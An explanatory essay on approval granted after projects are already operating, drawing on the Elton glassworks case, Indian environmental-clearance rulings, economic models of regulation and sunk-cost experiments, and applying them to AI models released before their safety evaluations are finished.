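# Approval after the fact: when projects, products and AI models are in use before their safety review is finished

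## Approval before the act and approval after it

Many laws forbid anyone to build a factory, sell a medicine or mine a hillside until a public authority has examined the likely harm and given permission, which is called prior approval. Sometimes the authority gives permission only after the factory is built or the product is in use, which is called retroactive approval (lawyers also write "ex post facto" or "retrospective"). An amnesty gives retroactive approval to a whole class of existing violators at once, usually for a fee and on conditions.

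The glassworks at Elton, near Chester in north-west England, got planning permission only after it was built and producing glass. Quinn Glass began preparing the site, a former power station, in October 2003 for what it intended to be the largest glass container factory in Europe. It had permission for a smaller plant and expected the local councils to amend it. But the councils could not lawfully permit the larger one without an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects on which the public may comment. In the High Court judgment *Ardagh Glass Ltd v Chester City Council & Anor* (2009), which sets out this history, Judge David Mole recorded Quinn's admission that it took a "calculated risk". Quinn applied for permission in July 2004, during construction, and produced its first glass for customers in May 2005, six months before a public inquiry into the application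 opened. In January 2007 the minister responsible for planning refused permission, considering the application as if the factory had not been built. The factory kept making glass, and Quinn applied again in 2008, this time with an environmental statement. In April 2009, after Mole had ordered enforcement, the council told Quinn to stop production and take down the unauthorised buildings. Four months later the same council's planning officers recommended approval, as the trade site letsrecycle reported in *Officers recommend planning approval for Quinn*. Quinn received permission in November. Glass Online put the plant at £300 million and its workforce at 700.

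The same factory was refused permission and then granted it less than three years later. The fact that it was already built may have been only part of the reason. The 2007 refusal had invited a new application that corrected the defects, and the officers' recommendation came with terms, including more rail freight, an acoustic barrier and fixed lorry routes. The council was also supposed to proceed as if the plant had not been built, but everyone involved knew that 700 people worked there.

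### Why review comes first

The European Union's directive on environmental assessment asks authorities to consider effects on the environment "at the earliest possible stage" of planning and decision-making. The most obvious reason is that alternatives are still available then. India's ordinary procedure, in force since 2006, has up to four steps: officials screen the project to see whether it needs a full study, set the scope of that study, hear the people the project would affect, and then appraise the project. The developer has to examine alternative sites, technologies and layouts. In 2021 the environment ministry added a procedure for projects already under way or finished. In *Vanashakti versus Union of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India compared the two procedures before striking down the newer one. The appraisal committee had to treat a completed project "as if it was a new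 proposal", but it had no other site to examine, and any public hearing was "at best a post-mortem upon a settled state of affairs".

Early review can also prevent harm that late review can only put a price on. The Indian judges said that damage to rare species and the large-scale displacement of indigenous people may be irreversible by the time any remedy takes effect. Assessors who arrive late also have no undisturbed site to measure against.

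Refusing a project also does little harm while it has only been designed. The applicant loses its design work and whatever it hoped to earn, but nobody yet has a job there or a mortgage that depends on one.

Mole argued, reasonably, that an assessment after construction is "likely to be more comprehensive and more accurate" because it relies more on observation and measurement and less on hypothesis. He also thought competent assessors could reconstruct the conditions before building and judge the project against them. He is probably right about accuracy, at least for harms that appear quickly. But a rough forecast made while damage can still be avoided is often more useful than precise knowledge of it afterwards. Mole conceded that the public has a harder time getting a dispassionate hearing once a development is "an accomplished fact", and he would have allowed retroactive approval only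 in exceptional circumstances, where the developer gains no advantage from building before getting approval.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

"It launched before the review was finished" can describe quite different conduct.

- There was no review at all. This need not mean bad faith. Formaldehyde makers in two Indian states built and ran their plants with consents from the state pollution boards, which did not know that such plants also needed environmental clearance, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Neetu Solvents v. Vineet Nagar & Ors* (2026).

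- Someone did the review but did not publish it. The decision to launch may have been perfectly sound. What is missing is any way for outsiders to check it, or to object while an objection could still change something.

- The review had begun but was unfinished at launch. Elton was in this position in May 2005, with glass leaving the factory and the inquiry still to come. Courts can also create it. An American judge who finds a permit unlawful may cancel it, which is called vacatur, or may choose "remand without vacatur", under which the agency redoes its work while the permit stays in force.

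- An authority approved the launch on condition that evidence follows. Here the regulator knows what is missing and has agreed to wait for it, as drug regulators sometimes do for a medicine that patients urgently need. Everything then depends on what happens if the evidence never comes.

Elton is a small warning about that last arrangement, although the promise there was about construction, not evidence. The 2009 permission required a working rail terminal within two years. Quinn missed the deadline, blaming new demands from the rail operator and trouble with drainage pumps, and said it had already spent £500,000 on the scheme. The council told the Chester Chronicle that enforcement "would not be appropriate at this time". That may well have been reasonable, but it left the factory running without the working rail terminal the council had required.

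An unpublished review and an unfinished one are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases an outsider sees no report. Only the dates when the tests ended, when someone made the decision and when the report appeared can show which it was. A developer that publishes a report a month after launch may have finished every test before launch, or may still have been testing during that month.

### What weighs on a late decision

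An official who decides late is under pressures that hardly exist for one who decides early. Four of them matter most.

Sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no decision can recover. The sunk-cost fallacy is carrying on because of that spending when the future costs and benefits favour stopping. The Chester Chronicle reported that a judge in the Elton litigation described the millions spent and the large workforce hired as "the taking of a calculated risk". On that view, whoever took the risk should bear the loss.

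Removal cost is what people would lose from now on if the thing went away. It includes demolition, lost output and the losses of people who have come to depend on the thing (their dependence is called reliance). People often confuse removal cost with sunk cost. Suppose a plant cost £300 million to build. Keeping it would bring its owner, workers and customers another £200 million and do £250 million of harm to its neighbours, a net loss of £50 million. The plant should go if demolition costs £20 million but stay if it costs £80 million, and the £300 million doesn't affect either decision because it has already been spent.

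When Lord Justice Sullivan rejected the rival glassmaker's appeal in *Ardagh Glass Ltd v Chester City Council & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2010), he pointed out that "the process of removal might itself cause serious environmental harm". The Indian judges in *Vanashakti* held that the violator's own financial loss is no reason to relax the rule, but that the position of homebuyers and workers who had no part in the violation can be a reason.

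Claims of reliance still deserve checking. In *Pahwa Plastics Pvt. Ltd. and Another v. Dastak NGO and Others* (2022), the Supreme Court of India let two companies keep running formaldehyde plants without clearance, and wrote that the companies' units employed about 8,000 people. The Pahwa plant had 10 to 15 workers. One of the same judges explained in the 2026 formaldehyde ruling that the larger number covered all such manufacturing units. That number is a fair reason to consider the whole industry, but the 2022 judgment had attributed those jobs to the two companies.

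Irreversible harm, meaning harm that remains even if its cause is removed, is the best reason to wait before an act, but afterwards it weakens the case for removing the cause. If a developer has already drained a wetland and built houses on it, demolishing the houses does not bring back the birds. An official deciding whether to let the houses stand will therefore find that much of the environmental benefit of demolition has gone.

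The people who benefit from a project also gain political weight once it is operating. A factory's future workers don't know who they are until it opens, but after that they have a member of parliament and perhaps a union to represent them. When the government let the Elton permission stand, the local MP told the Chester Chronicle that nearly 700 families "can sleep soundly". About 70 local people had supported the rival firm's opposition, and some residents complained of noisy lorries. It is not obvious that the outcome should have been different, but by then the beneficiaries were an identifiable group with political influence, which they had not been in 2003.

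Only the first of these pressures involves an error of reasoning. An official who ignores the money already spent may still approve a project they would have refused before it was built, because removing it is expensive and some of the harm can't be undone. Yielding to political pressure may be unjust, but it isn't a miscalculation. Better training for officials would solve much of the problem if the fallacy were the main cause of these approvals. But if the other pressures matter more, clear thinking at the late stage won't help much, and a developer who foresees the outcome has a reason to build first.

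### How an AI model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it by adjusting its parameters (the many numbers that determine its behaviour) using very large amounts of data. The developer's own staff usually use the finished model before the public does, often for weeks or months, while they test and change it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

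Internal use goes beyond testing, though. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research itself, with little outside oversight. A model can therefore be in use before its review is finished even when the company holds back the public release, and the company's own staff may be the first to rely on it.

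A safety evaluation tests what the model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon or whether it deceives its users. The results are supposed to inform the decision to release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options, and different levels of risk may call for different ones. The developer typically describes the evaluations in a public report called a system card or model card. Outside testers may also get some time with the model before release, called an access window. They have mostly worked through external interfaces, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and so have seen little of how the company uses and governs the model internally. The heads of frontier AI companies have recently committed to giving independent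 evaluators access like an employee's.

A release is easier to reverse when the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on computers its provider controls. Users send requests over the internet and never hold the model, so the provider can cut off or restrict access, or swap in a corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot delete the copies other people have made.

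Withdrawing a hosted model requires no demolition, so in that respect it should be far easier than removing a glassworks. But customers build products and habits around a model, perhaps within weeks, and this reliance makes it harder to withdraw. Releasing open weights is almost completely irreversible. If an evaluation finishes after the weights are published, its findings can be used to warn people, but the weights cannot be recalled. The training costs are sunk whether the model is hosted or open.

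A deeper difference from Elton is that Quinn needed permission from somebody else. The company that trains an AI model has usually run most of the tests and made the release decision itself, often with no law requiring prior approval, so there may be no violation to forgive and no separate official to feel the pressure. The comparison could fail for this reason, but it could also be stronger than it looks, because a developer judging its own product late has spent the money itself and answers to the customers who would lose out if the product were withdrawn.

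It is thus an open question whether AI models released before their safety evaluations finish face the same pressures towards staying in use, and which institutional designs have resisted them. The evidence is uneven. Economic models can show when building first is profitable, given their assumptions. Experiments can isolate the effect of sunk costs, but mostly with stakes far below £300 million. Court rulings give the judges' reasons, but only for disputes that somebody could afford to bring. Permit and amnesty records cover many more cases, but seldom show what an authority would have decided if nothing had been built. The history of medicines and other regulated products adds cases in which the missing evidence eventually arrived and others in which it did not. The record for AI covers only a few years and consists mainly of release dates, system cards, withdrawals and company policies.

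## What economic models predict once something is built

Suppose a factory would cost £60 million to build and £40 million to demolish. It would bring £100 million in benefits and do £120 million of harm to its neighbours. For simplicity, assume that the owner receives all of the benefits and bears none of the harm, and that both begin only when the factory starts running.

Suppose a factory would bring benefits of 100, cost 60 to build and cause harm of 120. A regulator reviewing the plans would refuse it, because the net result is 100 − 60 − 120 = −80. If the owner has already built the factory, the 60 is gone whatever the regulator decides. Keeping the factory then gives 100 − 120 = −20 and removing it gives −40, so the regulator keeps it. Experiments have found that past spending sways people, but even a regulator that ignores the 60 completely approves a factory it would have refused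 at the planning stage.

The owner can do the same sums in advance and see that the factory will stay, so building will earn 100 − 60 = 40. The owner therefore builds first and applies afterwards, and society ends up 80 worse off than if nobody had built anything.

The same result holds over a wide range of harm. The regulator refuses the plans if the harm exceeds 40 (the benefit minus the building cost) but removes a finished factory only if the harm exceeds 140 (the benefit plus the removal cost). A factory whose harm falls between those figures would be refused as a plan but allowed to stay once built. The gap of 100 is the building cost plus the removal cost, so cheaper removal narrows it but doesn't close it. Even if demolition were free, the regulator should refuse a factory doing 90 of harm beforehand (100 − 60 − 90 = −50) but let it stay once built (100 − 90 = +10), because the 60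 spent on building can't be recovered.

### How large a fine would stop the owner

One remedy is to let the factory stand and fine the owner. A fine transfers money without destroying anything, so the regulator has less reason to hesitate over a fine than over demolition.

If the authorities catch half of those who build without permission, an owner who does so gains 40 whether caught or not, and pays the fine half the time. Building loses money on average only if 0.5 × fine > 40, so the fine must exceed 80. A fine of 40 would take away a caught owner's whole profit but still not deter anyone, because half of the violators never pay it.

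This works only if the owner can pay. A company with just 50 to lose faces an expected penalty of at most 25, and the authorities would have to catch more than 80% of violators to deter it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) includes a similar limit: the penalty for a harmful technology rises with its level of development only up to a cap. Payment can also come very late. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) begins with the paint maker Sherwin-Williams, which a California court ordered in 2019 to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint, a product banned in 1978.

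*Certified Safe* (2024), a case for prior approval of frontier AI models, argues that liability would fall short because the harm could bankrupt the company responsible. Negligence is also hard to prove for such poorly understood systems, and a firm that follows ordinary industry practice will probably escape liability. These are good objections to relying on compensation, but they are a little weaker against a fine for releasing without permission, since a deterrent fine depends on what the company gains (40 in the example) and not on the harm it does. A rich company might be able to pay the fine even if it could never compensate the victims. But the regulator would have to know the gain, which the company has every reason to understate, and a fine large enough to shut the factory would have the same effect as a demolition order.

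### Why the threat to demolish isn't credible

The threat of demolition would deter the owner without any fine, if the owner believed it. An owner caught before earning anything would lose the 60 spent on building and pay 40 for removal, a total loss of 100. With even odds of being caught, an owner who builds would lose 30 on average. But carrying out the threat costs society 40, while relenting costs 20.

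Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard treatment of the problem, is mostly about inflation and taxes, but one of its examples is houses on a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once people have built, the government does best to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and army engineers then build the levees. If everyone were sure that no levees would come, nobody would live there, and the government would never have to leave anyone unprotected.

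Kydland and Prescott stress that the government in their example considers all the future effects of each decision. But when it decides whether to build levees, it can't change the earlier choices that people made in expectation of them. The builders need only a rough idea of how the government will react. Patents raise the same problem, except that the inventor, who acted first, is the one who loses. Once an inventor has produced something useful, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but if a government always did so, there would soon be few new inventions.

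Their remedy was to bind the policymaker in advance with a rule, such as a law against building on the flood plain. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a flat ban on flood relief from more flexible rules, which set out beforehand how to respond in different circumstances.

Enforcing a rule costs something each time someone breaks it. In the factory example, demolition costs 20 more than relenting, but each factory that is never built saves 80. Demolition is therefore worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more than one new factory for every four demolished. A regulator who treats every case as the last will ignore that benefit. Amnesties may encourage more building, since people who have seen one may expect another, and there is some evidence that they build in anticipation of it.

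A regulator that acts late can let bad projects continue even when nobody has broken a rule. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a firm that needs permission to begin an activity and a regulator that learns the activity's true effect only after it has begun. The regulator then undoes the activity only if the future damage exceeds the cost of undoing it, so some activities continue that, in hindsight, it should have blocked.

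The firm also partly controls the cost of undoing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm that can choose this cost will set it higher than is good for society. If the factory cost only 15 to remove, removing it would be better than keeping it (−15 against −20). But an owner who can raise the cost to 25, perhaps by supplying heat to the houses next door, can keep it. Their own example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 and later began integrating the two platforms, so that separating them would cost more.

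Whether regulators undo a project depends largely on whose losses they count. If they ignore the firm's profits and removal costs, they will undo anything that harms the rest of the public, however expensive that is for the firm. The *Vanashakti* judges came close to this position when they set aside the violator's own losses. A firm facing such a regulator gains from making removal expensive for other people, for example by hiring many workers, but not from raising its own removal costs.

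### Deciding while the harm is still uncertain

So far the regulator has known the harm exactly, which real regulators almost never do. Suppose instead that a project with the same benefit of 100 and building cost of 60 will cause a harm of either 0 or 60, with equal chances, and that nobody can undo the harm once the project exists. The average harm is 30, so approving the project now gives an average gain of 100 − 60 − 30 = 10. If a study will reveal the true harm within a year, waiting for it gives an average gain of 20 before counting the cost of delay, because half the time the project proves harmless and goes ahead for a gain of 40, and otherwise nobody builds it. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay costs less than 10.

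That extra 10 is the option value of waiting, or "quasi-option value" in the environmental literature. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. The argument applies even if no one is averse to risk, as long as the decision is hard to reverse and better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as a deduction from the benefits of going ahead, so going ahead can still be the better choice if those benefits are large enough.

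In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences while it is young and easy to change. By the time the consequences are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming", as quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered its design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue.

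In the factory example, the cost of removal is low while the harm is unknown and higher by the time anyone can measure the harm. Collingridge's dilemma can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, and waiting for a study doesn't help if the information comes only from widespread use. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, start from a similar difficulty in regulating AI and argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should make radical efforts to keep options open.

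### Approval, withdrawal and liability compared

Regulators can act both before and after release, and several economists have tried to work out the best combination. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a product that is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which. Before release, the firm pays for tests, whose public results raise or lower the probability that the product is good. After release, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps faster or slower than before. This evidence costs nothing to collect, but society suffers in the meantime if the product is bad.

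An ideal planner would use three cut-offs for that probability:

- Abandon the product if the probability falls too low during testing.
- Release it if the probability climbs high enough.
- Withdraw it after release if the probability drops below a level somewhere between those two.

The firm earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so left alone it would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it.

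Henry and colleagues then compare ways of correcting this. Under liability, the firm pays for every period in which a bad product is on the market. If the firm captures the whole social benefit of a good product, charging it for the full harm produces the ideal outcome. But much of the benefit of a product such as a vaccine goes to people who never pay the firm. In that case, full liability makes the firm give up on testing too soon and withdraw the product too readily, so the charge should be lower.

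A regulator that can order withdrawal can have the product withdrawn at the same point without taking the firm's money. The firm then has more to gain from a successful product and tests for longer before giving up. It may also release the product earlier, depending on the details.

Under authorisation, the regulator sets the standards for release and withdrawal, but the firm decides how long to keep testing. The best combination of standards and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to outsiders. If that share is small, the regulator should apply the ideal standards and add some liability, because the firm would otherwise keep testing unpromising products for too long. If the share is large, the regulator should impose no liability and make both standards more lenient than the ideal, so that the firm keeps an incentive to test.

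These results depend on two assumptions that the factory example does not make. In the basic model, withdrawal costs nothing (Henry and colleagues note that a cost would be easy to add), and the planner can commit to the cut-offs at the outset. If removal were free, the regulator would remove the factory that does 120 of harm, since removing it gives 0 and keeping it gives −20. The model is therefore a good guide to combining the tools when removal costs little and everyone believes the regulator will keep to its cut-offs, but it is much less useful in the cases where late approval is hardest to resist.

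Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, ask who will look for a product's harms. In their model, the regulator cannot investigate until the product is on the market. The firm can investigate earlier, but only by taking resources away from development, which makes success less likely. They find that rules that make the regulator act efficiently after release also remove the firm's reason to investigate beforehand.

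If the expected harm is modest, an efficient regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so a firm that investigates and finds harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown and imposes the maximum fine where the harm is known. Investigating might then save the product from a ban, but the fine would take all the profit. Either way, the firm does better not to investigate. Giving it a reason to investigate requires accepting some decisions that are inefficient later on, such as letting the regulator ban a product without proof of harm even though the expected harm is small.

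In Figueroa and colleagues' model, competition makes each firm search less for harm because searching slows it down, although several firms each searching a little can sometimes discover more than a monopolist would. They mention OpenAI and other AI companies as motivating examples, but they restrict the model mainly to products that nobody can easily modify once the harm is known. Hosted AI models are easier to modify, so the conclusion applies better to open-weight models.

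In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector can adopt it or wait. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. With each year that passes without a disaster, everyone comes to believe that one is less likely.

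In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path is to adopt a new technology first in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest and to speed up later. In an illustration, they assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, with an average wait of 20 years if it does. They also assume that half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the new technology and that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, their updated estimate of the 20% chance is about 8%. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 years when it grows at 3.8%.

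Surprisingly, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, because the potential damage also grows faster and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The opposite holds when the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces.

Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this by taxing use, with higher rates in sectors that are more likely to get stuck with the technology, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that there is huge uncertainty about the true values. Their most important assumption for late approval is that society learns at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, so waiting does not slow learning.

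### When it is better to go ahead and find out

Waiting often produces no new information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish information that arrives without the project from information that only the project can produce. They concede that the case for building something is stronger when building is the only way to learn. An oil company, for example, finds out whether a field holds oil by drilling. But a botanist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone felling the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental decisions were more like this.

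The distinction can change the decision about the factory. If there is a three in four chance that the factory is harmless and a one in four chance that it does 480 in harm, the average harm is still 120, and building it still gives −80 if nobody ever reconsiders. But if running the factory briefly reveals which case is true, the regulator can let a harmless factory stay, for a gain of 40, and remove a harmful one, for a loss of 60 + 40 = 100. The average is then 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 100 = 30 − 25 = +5, so the factory is worth trying.

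But the gain disappears if even a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm arrive before anyone knows the answer, because the average then falls to −4.5. A test that revealed the truth before construction would be worth more than the trial, because it would avoid the 100 and raise the average to 30. Early use is therefore the better choice only if no test can supply the information, or if testing would cost more than 25, including the cost of delay.

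Ottaviani and Wickelgren reach similar conditions with more general mathematics. Letting an activity begin makes more sense when it is easy to undo, when its effects are very uncertain, and when those effects will last long enough for what is learned to be useful. They also find that the threat of reversal can improve a firm's behaviour, and suggest that Facebook may have limited forwarding of WhatsApp messages to win regulators' goodwill. The same threat can deter worthwhile projects, and in some of those cases the regulator does better to promise not to revisit its decision. Joshua Gans favours acting late more strongly, and argues that after-the-fact tools, especially liability, outperform prior restrictions in many scenarios. He treats AI as an important application.

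Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society may learn things from early adoption that it couldn't learn otherwise, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors. That seems right, and it supports a small trial more than a full launch. How small the trial can be depends on how much use it takes to reveal the problem. A side effect that strikes one user in a million almost certainly won't appear in a trial with a thousand people.

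Another condition is that somebody must be willing to act on bad news. In the original example, only a finding of more than 140 would lead to removal, so a trial unlikely to find that much would have no influence on the regulator's decision.

### Two predictions for AI models

A hosted model needs no demolition, so we assume a removal cost of 5 and leave the other figures unchanged. For an open-weight model, the removal cost stays at 40, but we assume that surviving copies keep doing 90% of the harm (108 of the 120) after the developer withdraws the model.

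| Already in use | Keep | Withdraw | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, removal cost 40 | −20 | −40 | Keep |
| Hosted model, removal cost 5 | −20 | −5 | Withdraw |
| Open-weight model, removal cost 40, 90% of harm survives | −20 | −40 − 108 = −148 | Keep |

The open-weight result doesn't depend on the removal cost of 40. At a cost of 5, withdrawal would still give −113. These figures count the harm from surviving copies but not their benefits. If 90% of the benefits survive too, withdrawal gives −58, which is still worse than −20.

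Economic models predict that evaluations finished after release can still change what happens to hosted AI models. If the tests reveal serious harm, the model should be withdrawn, at least while few people depend on it. The case for removal weakens as customers come to rely on the model. If their dependence adds 1 to the removal cost every week and nothing else changes, keeping and removing the model are equally good after fifteen weeks, and keeping it is better after that. Models withdrawn because of bad findings should therefore mostly be new or little used.

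This prediction assumes a decision-maker who counts everyone's losses. A company deciding for itself compares earning 100 with paying 5, and will keep the model unless it expects to bear more than 105 of the 120 in harm through lawsuits, fines or lost reputation. So if companies leave harmful hosted models running soon after launch, when removal is still cheap, it is probably because the harm falls on other people. Lowering the removal cost further would then do little good.

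Economic models predict that open-weight models will rarely be withdrawn after release and that withdrawal will achieve little. Developers also lose the option of trying a release and reversing it. In the example with a one in four chance of 480 in harm, a hosted model is worth trying even if a tenth of the benefit and harm comes before anyone knows whether it is harmful (+4.25 on average). With open weights, the average returns to −80 because withdrawal no longer helps if the model proves harmful. Developers who take the harm seriously should therefore test open-weight models more thoroughly before release than comparable hosted ones. Developers who test them less either don't expect much harm or don't expect to bear it themselves.

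## Experiments on sunk cost and on sticking with a failing course

The regulator in the factory example kept a harmful plant without counting the money already spent on it. People often do count past spending, and an official who did so would keep even more projects, including some that cost little to remove. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, mostly by varying what people have already spent or decided and asking what they would do next.

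### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer ran an experiment on the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at a university theatre in Ohio. The ticket seller charged each buyer one of three prices at random: the full $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, while the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, there was no significant difference between the groups.

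This is a clean test, because everyone held the same tickets and only the price they had paid differed. But only 54 people remained after Arkes and Blumer dropped six who were buying as couples, and the differences among them pass the usual threshold for significance only on a one-sided test. The $2 discount also had as much effect as the $7 one, which is odd if the amount spent is what matters.

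Their best-known result comes from a questionnaire in which students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar but faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. Other students read that the company had not yet spent anything on such a plane, and that an employee wanted to use its last $1 million of research funds to develop one against the same competition. Only 10 of 60 agreed.

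The students who had already "spent" the money also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success than the other students did (41% against 34%). If officials do the same, the error will be hard to spot, because an official could leave past spending out of the calculation and still overestimate the project's future benefits.

The aircraft experiment isolates the effect of sunk cost less well than the theatre one. A company that has already spent $9 million on a $10 million project gets the whole result for the last $1 million. Students who were asked about starting a project could only spend $1 million on a $1 million project or, in a follow-up where 10 of 60 again chose to spend, $10 million on a $10 million project. So part of the gap between 41 of 48 and 10 of 60 could reflect sensible judgement about value rather than sunk cost.

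Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time the opponents challenged the licence, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the industry. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but the executive, like the owner in the factory example, could succeed even if the regulator ignored sunk costs.

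### Money for a failing division

Escalation of commitment means continuing with a course of action, often by putting more into it, even though the results so far are bad. The founding experiment is in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), in which 240 students at the University of Illinois played a company's financial officer. Some students chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had made that choice. They then saw five years of results, which showed the chosen division recovering for some students and declining for others, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

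Staw found that students gave more money to an earlier choice when they had made it themselves, and also when it had gone badly. They gave the most when both were true. He explained this as self-justification, in which people put in more money to avoid admitting that their first decision was wrong.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 400 Americans and replicated half of the result (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). The averages below are in millions of dollars, out of the $20 million available.

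| Given to the division chosen first | Participant chose it | Someone else chose it |
|---|---|---|
| It recovered | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| It declined | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Responsibility had about as much effect as in the original, with a difference of 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.49 in the original. But this time failure made people give less money, and there was no sign that responsibility and failure together had an effect beyond their separate ones. Even the people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the new money.

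Self-justification may not explain the responsibility effect either. People who chose a division presumably thought it had the better prospects, while many who inherited a choice might have picked the other division. Some of the gap between 8.41 and 6.99 could therefore be a difference of opinion about the two businesses.

In another attempt in 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who "simply invested more in more promising projects". Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a later experiment in which people decide whether to keep up a bet on when a bus will arrive. Having made the bet oneself had a large effect on this decision in the original experiment, but the effect was close to zero among the 568 participants in the repeat.

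### How large the effect is

The evidence that past spending makes people continue is stronger than the evidence that failure does. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 100 results from experiments and other studies that varied how much money people had already spent. The average effect was 0.496 standard deviations, which means that a typical person with the larger sunk cost leaned further towards continuing than roughly 69% of the people with a smaller one or none. The effect was 0.58 for using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for putting more money into an unfinished project, which is closer to late approval. This difference was not statistically significant.

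The 0.44 reflects more than the effect of sunk cost. Roth and colleagues took the effects as the original studies reported them, and these often included other influences, such as the wish to finish what one has started. Results for projects also varied a lot. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the many possible causes of escalation, including sunk cost.

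Most of these studies used imaginary money, and two well-known studies that didn't rely on imaginary scenarios found little sunk cost effect. When Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices, those who paid more did not use it more. In a computer treasure hunt by Friedman and colleagues, most players ignored what they had paid to reach an island when they decided whether to keep digging there. Roth and colleagues reply that the Zambian households could store the product, so they had less reason to use it soon, and that people may notice a price less in ordinary life than in a questionnaire. But among studies of unfinished projects, the few surveys and field studies found larger effects than the studies that used imaginary scenarios.

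In the newest large replication, *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked 821 Americans to choose between projects, with or without an earlier investment. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the effect was 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time. The original 2001 experiment found 0.32 for money and almost nothing for time.

Good evidence shows that past spending has a moderate effect on people's decisions, but the evidence that bad news makes them more committed to a failing course is much weaker. This is mildly encouraging for late review, because a finding of harm should usually reduce support for a project, though perhaps by less than the harm warrants.

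### What makes stopping harder

Responsibility for the earlier spending probably matters, but not in every setting. When Arkes and Blumer described the aircraft company in the third person, 37 of 58 students (64%) would have finished the plane, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company. In another of their questionnaires, students imagined they had paid for two ski trips that fell on the same weekend, $100 for one and $50 for the other. More than half chose the more expensive trip, although they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Their choices did not differ significantly when they imagined they had won the trips instead.

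A 1990 study by Garland found that people's willingness to spend more on a project rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent. This could reflect either sunk cost or closeness to completion, because a project that has used 90% of its budget normally has only 10% left to pay, which is a good reason to continue. Either way, a developer who wants late approval benefits from being nearly finished when the review begins.

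An audience may add to the pressure to continue. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, a preprint on two experiments that required real effort, found that participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this result, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, a minister who has publicly praised a factory will find it harder to close the factory than one who has kept quiet.

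Roth and colleagues found that the sunk-cost effect of buying a ticket fades with time after payment, as it did in the Ohio theatre, but that the effect for an unfinished project was strongest after a long delay. They suggest that the elapsed time itself becomes an investment, although their data can't separate its effect from that of the money people keep adding.

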